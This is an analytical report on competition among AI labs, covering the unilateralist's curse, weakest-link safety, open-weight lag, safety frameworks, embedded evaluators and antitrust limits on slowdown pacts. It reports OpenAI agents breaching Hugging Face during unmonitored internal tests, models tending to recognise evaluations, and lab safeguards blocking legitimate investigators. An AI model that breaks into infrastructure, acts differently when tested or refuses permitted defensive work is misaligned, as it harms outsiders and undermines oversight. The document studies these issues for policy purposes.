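OpenAI was careful in some of its work. It already monitored many of its training runs, but it wasn't running those monitors on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what was happening. A lab's overall risk is itself a combination of the risks from many activities, and a lab that is careful with its products can be careless with an internal test, as Anthropic's breaches also show.

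Most of what outsiders know about the incident's causes comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the warning signs in May. OpenAI attributes the incident to its models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and a poor response to early warnings. It doesn't say whether commercial pressure contributed to the gaps, so the incident is good evidence that one lab's failure can harm outsiders but weak evidence that competition causes such failures.

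### Mistakes by labs that mean well

In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for all because any one of them can take a step alone. In the paper's model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of a step, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it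 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to take an unsafe step, such as releasing a model's weights or letting AI systems run their own research. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one takes it. With ten labs, the chance is 65%.

Every actor in the model wants what is best for everyone, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. As a group gets larger, its average estimate of a step's value tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it, and the actor with the highest estimate is the one who acts. So the curse would apply even to several altruistic labs with no commercial rivalry. When a step is beneficial, though, having many actors helps, because one of them will probably take it even if others are too cautious.

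Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy.

- **Share information.** If the labs compare their data and reasons before anyone acts, they may come to agree. This takes time, and sometimes disclosing the information is itself the dangerous step. People who have seen the same evidence can still disagree, too.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** A lab should ask what it would believe about the step if every other lab had judged it unsafe, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one worked example, both the true values of steps and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should act on any positive estimate, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of at least 1.
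- **Defer to the group.** The labs can follow a law, hold a vote or let one of them decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action.

In the five-lab example, letting a single lab decide for all would reduce the chance of a mistake from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it to 0.9%, because at least three labs would have to make the same mistake independently.

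A vote only works if the losers respect the result, and Bostrom and colleagues note that a participant might vote while intending to go ahead regardless. They also point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out anyone who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among frontier labs would likewise exclude everyone who decided against building frontier AI. National laws may not help much either, because the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

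American microbiologists set a precedent for deferring to the group in 1974, when they agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may be able to.

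Critics of the idea point to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that a lot of progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that some extra boldness did them good. AI companies seem unlikely to be too deferential. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible steps, since even a good average matters little if one mistake is permanent.

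*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is true, but this caution is the second remedy, and it works only if every lab, including the most confident one, recognizes that it could be wrong.

The 41% also depends on the errors being independent. Labs read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If all five always made the same mistake, the figure would be 10%. But labs could also share a bias towards thinking their work is safe, which would raise each lab's chance of error above 10%.

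### Safety that depends on the worst lab or the best

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other possibilities. The amount of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution, as with a city wall that protects people only as well as its lowest section does. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people look for a cure and one success is enough.

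AI safety includes both kinds.

| Task | Depends mostly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous systems under control | The worst lab | One escape may be enough |
| Refusing to help attackers | The worst lab | Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards |
| Inventing a better safety method | The best lab | Others can copy it |
| Finding a flaw in widely used software | The best lab | One report lets the maker fix it |
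| Using the method or installing the fix | The worst lab or user | Whoever doesn't is still exposed |

Hirshleifer's main result sounds encouraging for the tasks that depend on the worst lab. People undersupply weakest-link goods less than standard public goods, and best-shot goods more. Nobody can leave a weakest-link good to others, because others can't make up for a missing contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found the same pattern in experiments, with the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods.

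The result is less encouraging when the participants differ. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the level of a weakest-link good depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose two labs can each reduce the risk of disaster through effort, with diminishing returns, so that the risk after *x* units of effort is *e*^(−*x*), where *e* is about 2.718. A lab that values avoiding disaster at *v*, and whose cost per unit of effort is *c*, stops when the remaining risk is *c*/*v*. A lab that values avoiding disaster at 20 times the cost of a unit therefore accepts a 5% risk, while one that values it at only 4 times the cost accepts 25%.

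| Value of safety to each lab, relative to cost | Kind of good | Risk if the labs choose separately | Risk if they maximise their joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | Weakest link | 5% | 5% |
| 20 and 20 | Best shot | 5% | 2.5% |
| 20 and 4 | Weakest link | 25% | 8.3% |
| 20 and 4 | Best shot | 5% | 4.2% |

When safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least careful lab, two similar labs can provide the amount that is best for the two of them, though they may provide less if each expects the other to do little. When one lab cares much less than the other, the risk is three times what would be best for the two together. Varian also shows that if costs differ, adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom precautions are very expensive.

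In a pure weakest-link system, the lab that cares more about safety has no reason to take more precautions than the other, so it would cut its own to match. But real labs can also fail separately, as in the example with three labs, so a careful lab still reduces the risk, though a careless rival limits how much.

Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a legal standard of due care. A lab that meets the standard owes nothing if the system fails, and a lab that falls short pays for the other lab's losses. Making each lab pay for the other's losses regardless of how careful it was does not work in general. The due-care standard assumes that a court can judge how careful each lab was and that a lab can pay for the harm it causes, but a lab may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

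### How capability gets past a careful lab

A careful lab can keep its own dangerous model off the market, but it can't stop other labs from gaining the same capabilities for long. The safety of the whole field therefore also depends on how careful those other labs are.

The most visible route is open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These models have benefits, including privacy, lower costs and some kinds of safety research that need access to the weights. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developers of open-weight models can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards.

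Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the time between the two releases.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
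| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, come from its *Open-weight models*, and the most recent ones come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber capability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Epoch's later estimate, which is based on different tests, is at the upper end of AISI's new range.

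Open models may also be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it far behind the leading American models on the hardest cyber tasks. It was still the best open-weight model they had tested on cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

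Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer learn from a better model without seeing its weights. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese labs have made much of their progress this way, though several deny it. A careful lab can partly limit distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware estimates that these defences, together with tighter American restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, could extend Chinese labs' lag to about nine months.

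Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model immediately and can remove its safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any country's lead short-lived. Good security reduces this danger, but a lab has to stop every attempt, including those by the best-equipped governments in the world.

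Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs or found a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. They can't legally take the weights, but knowing which approaches worked and which failed can save a rival months of experiments.

Even without any of these routes, other labs would make many of the same discoveries themselves. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that breached Hugging Face. A careful lab that holds back a capability can therefore delay its wider availability. If open-weight developers would otherwise follow, current estimates put that delay at roughly three to nine months.

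### What a careful leader can do for everyone else

The careful labs in these examples have so far reduced only their own risk, but the best argument for careful labs is that they can reduce everyone's. In the example of three labs with risks of 1%, 1% and 10%, if one careful lab develops defences that stop half of all dangerous failures, at any lab, before they do serious harm, the total risk falls from 11.8% to 5.9%. This is much lower than the 10.2% that the two careful labs achieved by cutting their own risks tenfold, and the defences don't need the careless lab's cooperation.

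Such defences are most plausible in cybersecurity. A lab with the best model can search important software for flaws and help to fix them before attackers have an equally good model. For this reason, AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time to prepare. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

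This works only if defenders have access to the leader's model and act before the lead runs out, and either condition can fail. When Hugging Face investigated its July breach, it first tried commercial frontier models, but the careful labs' safeguards treated its investigators as attackers and blocked the work. It used a Chinese open-weight model with fewer restrictions instead.

Attackers can also move faster than defenders. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defences have to reach the slowest users, so protection depends on them rather than on the best lab. It's also unclear what the equivalent of a software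 patch would be for a new biological weapon, or for an AI system already beyond human control.

A leader can also publish its safety methods. A method that lowers the cost of precautions could reduce risk even at a lab that doesn't care much about safety. In the weakest-link example, the less concerned lab accepted a risk of 25% because it valued safety at only 4 times the cost of a unit of effort. If a published method halves that cost, the lab accepts a risk of only 12.5%, even if the leader's arguments and example haven't made it care more about safety.

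This requires somebody to pay for the research, and the method has to work on other labs' models without revealing how to make them more capable. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that labs invest too little in safety research because it has high fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to others, which fits Hirshleifer's result about best-shot goods. (Trout works for a company that insures against AI risks and favours requiring labs to buy such insurance.) Labs also have to use the method. After the July breach, OpenAI found in a test based on the incident that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had not used them in the tests that went wrong. Publishing a safety method therefore does not ensure that rival labs will use it, since even the lab that developed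 it may fail to do so.

Finally, a leading lab could use its lead to slow down for a few months and work on safety, with no rival ahead of it to take advantage. If it is the first to see a dangerous capability, it can also warn governments and other labs before those labs reach the same point.

The leading lab needs to know that it is ahead, which is hard when rivals keep their best models secret. It also needs to keep its weights secure, because a theft could end its lead immediately. Safety also has to improve during the extra time. If researchers solve an important problem or governments agree on rules, three months may help a great deal. If not, the rivals reach the same danger three months later with no better protection.

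All three strategies work better with a longer lead, but to stay ahead, a careful lab has to keep developing more capable models quickly. That leaves less time for its own precautions and gives its rivals more reason to hurry. If automated research let one lab pull years ahead, it might have time to be careful and still stay ahead, and the outcome would depend mostly on that lab. With a lead of a few months, a careful lab has to choose how much of that time to use for safety work, and once the lead is gone, the lab can no longer use it to protect anyone else.

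## Whether a careful lab can raise its rivals' standards

A careful lab can't make up for a careless rival, but it may be able to raise that rival's standards. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which one lab's good practice pushes its rivals to match it. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards because each fears losing to others that lower theirs.

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that its existence could reduce the world's risk from AI. Careful work inside the company isn't enough to achieve that, because a new lab adds its own risk and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Its good influence has to outweigh both effects.

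### How a practice could pass from one lab to another

Amodei gives the most detail about recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This makes sense, since good AI researchers are scarce and a lab won't want to lose them over a policy it could easily copy. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim.

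Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Recruitment can also lower rivals' standards, because if the researchers who care most about safety all go to Anthropic, the other labs have fewer people to argue for it.

Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence, but he gives no example. A lab can also publish its safety methods for rivals to use. In October 2025, for instance, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI models to test other models for bad behaviour.

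Finally, a lab can try out a rule on itself before asking legislators to impose it on everyone. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things, and describes the steps Anthropic has already taken toward this. Opponents find it harder to call a rule unworkable if one lab already follows it. This can help get binding rules passed, but they are still needed.

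Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. The leading company has more power to raise other labs' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He thinks a lab that isn't leading can still influence the others, though less.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published one that February, and xAI published a draft. Twelve developers now have a safety framework.

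OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of imitation, because it came only three months after Anthropic's and OpenAI had no deadline to meet. The promise companies made to governments in Seoul better explains when Meta and xAI published theirs. But that promise did not work on every signatory. Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gave the French developer Mistral an F for its safety framework and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, a D-.

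The same panel gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The five labs first published their frameworks in the same order. The earlier labs have had longer to improve theirs, but the pattern is also consistent with later adopters caring less about the frameworks and writing weaker ones.

Writing a safety framework is easy for a lab. Following it is harder when it stops the lab from doing something, as OpenAI's did for a few weeks in August 2026. Such constraints are the part of these frameworks that has spread least. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities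 grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The institute fears that these retreats will push other companies to lower their standards too, the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in July. A lab's example can presumably lower its rivals' standards as well as raise them. Military work may be a case of this. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The labs with stricter rules moved towards the labs without them, though people disagree about whether such work makes the world less safe.

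### Embedded evaluators

Outside testing of AI models is older than the idea of embedding the testers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR published its first findings on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. But the labs kept a lot of control. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

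Many of these tests also came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model can't catch a disaster that happens during training or internal use, and reveals little about how well the company monitors its models. The Hugging Face breach happened long before such a test would usually take place. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, became an embedded evaluator itself two months later.

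Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on September 12, and Altman followed with the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Altman also had his own reasons, because OpenAI was still trying to regain trust after the breach. Musk replied "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific, and Google DeepMind did not endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Outlook India.

A weaker form of the practice spread further on September 29, when Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the White House Accord. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but they could keep that pledge with an auditor who visits once a year and doesn't see what an employee sees.

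The labs then became less generous when they had to settle the details. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were on October 5 both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters, which first reported the story, that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

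Anthropic then conceded the main point. Its terms for METR, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, are the closest anyone has come to meeting the September pledge. OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

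| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with office space and company hardware | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| What they can examine | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models and records; for METR's first assessment, one large training run |
| What they can't examine | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; whatever OpenAI withholds from Apollo for security, technical or trade-secret reasons |
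| Talking to staff | METR asked for private interviews | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less expansive than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, said there was no Slack access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

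Anthropic is less open with its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

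All this costs little for a frontier lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That minimum averages $200 million a year, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

Labs worry more that evaluators will carry proprietary information to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, or stopping evaluators from working at two labs at once. Evaluators can also embarrass a lab, a risk that a lab avoids by hiding its reasoning. In May, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated AI research.

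So far, labs have spent money on embedded evaluation, given up some secrecy and accepted some embarrassment, but it has barely slowed them down. Apollo warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI also had reasons to act besides Anthropic's example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state called a loss of control, and that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the Accord.

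### Whether the labs are becoming more alike

If labs were copying the most careful one, their practices should become more alike. The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough test of this. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
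|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

One company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. The gap between the best and worst companies grew, even with Mistral left out. We shouldn't read much into single grades, though, because OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

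Over a longer period, the evidence for a race to the top is mixed, even among labs that compete for the same researchers and business customers. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score higher now. OpenAI has more than halved the gap between itself and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind trails by slightly more than before, and xAI has fallen further behind. Chinese developers probably feel less pressure to join such a race, because they mostly recruit elsewhere. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic on model evaluations, but no company involvement in the tests of DeepSeek's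 and Alibaba's models.

The index is a better measure of openness than of safety. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they have the four lowest scores. A lab with excellent precautions would also score badly if it disclosed little about them. Mistral told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models. The scores also don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

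### What customers reward

Competition might make AI safer even if no lab set an example. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given labs strong incentives to build better alignment tools. He doesn't spell out why, but the obvious reason is that customers want models that do what they ask. A coding assistant is a bad product if it deletes the wrong files or falsely reports that it tested its work.

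Rinehart's evidence comes from Petri, a test in which one AI model puts another through long, realistic scenarios to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A third model scores the result. During 2025, misalignment scores fell a lot at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. xAI was the exception, although it faced much the same market. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become more capable. Some of the improvement could also be an illusion, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

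I think the more serious problem is what customers can see.

Suppose an AI agent makes an annoying mistake once in 100 tasks and breaks into a stranger's computer once in 10 million. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks will see about ten annoying mistakes, but has only a 0.01% chance of seeing a break-in. If all customers together give it 10 billion tasks, there will be about 1,000 break-ins. Customers will switch to a rival over the annoying mistakes long before they notice the break-ins, and most victims won't be customers.

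Customers reward labs much more for reliability they can observe than for protecting other people from rare disasters. That protection can even lose a lab business, because customers dislike filters that block harmless requests. Customers also have little influence over models that a lab uses only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Large companies don't seem to be asking for this kind of protection either. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies in early 2026. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged no AI risks. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

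This evidence is indirect, because a company can worry about a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample also leaves out labs that weren't listed at the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the documents predate the Hugging Face breach, which may have made some buyers more demanding.

### A low standard and a faster race

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, so rivals who match it will not be safe either. The index gives his objection some support. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety (preparations for the most extreme risks), and the panel called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

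A low standard can still be worth spreading if labs or legislators later raise it. Mowshowitz's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to influence other labs, and that this encourages them to race too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much influence a new lab needs. Two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the total risk is 19%. A third lab joins with a risk of only 1%.

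| Net effect of the third lab on its rivals | Risk at each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its example outweighs the extra competition | 8% | 16.2% |
| The two effects cancel out | 10% | 19.8% |
| The extra competition outweighs its example | 11% | 21.6% |

The third lab makes the world safer only if it brings each rival's risk below about 9.5%. That target isn't demanding if the lab's example really influences its rivals, but nobody has measured whether Anthropic's net effect meets it. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy. That record includes rivals' frameworks and evaluators, but also products such as Claude Code, whose success gave OpenAI more reason to hurry.

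Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could try to raise its rivals' standards from second place, since Amodei admits that a lab can have influence without leading. Anthropic would then speed up frontier development less. But it would also attract fewer customers and recruits, so its example would put less pressure on rivals.

### Which practices spread

Labs have most readily copied one another's practices when those practices required few resources, were visible to recruits or officials, and left the labs in control. Publishing a safety framework and inviting outside testers both meet these conditions. Labs also adopt better alignment techniques without being forced to when the techniques make their products more useful.

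Other labs have only partly adopted embedded evaluation, because it requires a lab to give up some control over its secrets and reputation. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge but offered narrower access, and the other signatories of the Accord promised less from the start.

Promises to stop have done worst. Keeping one makes a lab fall behind its rivals and mostly protects people who aren't its customers, and the promise attracts few recruits until the lab has to keep it. The four leading American labs on the index have weakened or abandoned their promises, including the lab whose chief executive argues for a race to the top.

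Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks is a harder test of whether a careful lab can raise its rivals' standards than any safety framework, because the company lost time and outsiders can barely observe the delay. If OpenAI or Google chose to match it without a law or an incident to push them, that would be the best evidence so far that a careful lab can slow its rivals down as well as improve their written policies.

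## Ways to bind every lab in one country

A careful lab's example has not persuaded its rivals to promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. A rule that bound every lab might work better, because no lab would fall behind the others by obeying it. Within one country, such a rule could be an agreement among the labs, a voluntary accord with the government, or a law.

| | Agreement among labs | Voluntary accord | Law |
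|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Labs that choose to join | Companies that choose to sign | Every developer the law defines as covered |
| Outside checking | Whatever the members accept | An auditor each company hires | Anything from published reports to government tests |
| Penalty for breaking it | Loss of trust, or whatever the contract provides | Mostly bad publicity | Fines, or an order to stop |
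| Risk of capture | The members write the rules | The companies write the standards and pick the auditors | Companies lobby legislators and may influence the regulator |

The lab that most needs a rule can stay out of an agreement or an accord, but it can't opt out of a law. Labs could make an agreement next week, though, if that were legal.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

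- **Illegal in itself (*per se*).** If competitors simply fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, a court does not ask whether the agreement did any harm or whether they meant well.
- **Judged by its effects (the rule of reason).** For most other agreements, a court weighs the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

An agreement between labs to slow down AI could violate antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight says a court could treat it as an agreement among competitors to limit output, and that the wording would matter. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" is legally much riskier than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable.

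Antitrust law may prohibit labs from agreeing to slow down, even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a court could not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. Labs that defended a slowdown agreement on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

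For example, suppose a three-month delay costs customers $5 billion by postponing improvements, but spares people outside the market an expected $50 billion in harm. Society gains a net $45 billion. But a court that followed the engineers' case might count only the $5 billion cost, because preventing harm to outsiders is not a benefit to competition. The court would then be ignoring the same harm that labs have too little reason to prevent.

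The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects some joint projects from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures by their effects on competition, and a successful plaintiff can get only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that many joint safety projects could qualify, but that the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

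| What labs might do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or do safety research | Judged by its effects; the act may limit damages |
| Share incidents and safety methods | Usually judged by its effects, but riskier if labs reveal their release plans |
| Write a common technical standard | Usually judged by its effects, but riskier if it shuts out competitors |
| Pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability | Possibly illegal in itself; the act gives no shelter |
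| Ask Congress for a law that slows them all down | Generally legal, because antitrust law does not reach joint lobbying |

So labs can jointly ask for a limit that they may not be allowed to agree on among themselves. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

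### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order to stop the alleged conduct and a jury trial, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent all such subscribers in the country. They claim these subscribers would get less for their money under the alleged agreement.

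In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They rely on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. They don't claim that the companies' worries about safety are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present these statements as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

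It is unclear what, if anything, the companies agreed to. Altman's pledge concerned embedded evaluators, which Holland & Knight says require no coordination between competitors. Musk made no specific promise. The complaint also lists Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among those who agreed, though his company had reportedly not endorsed a slowdown.

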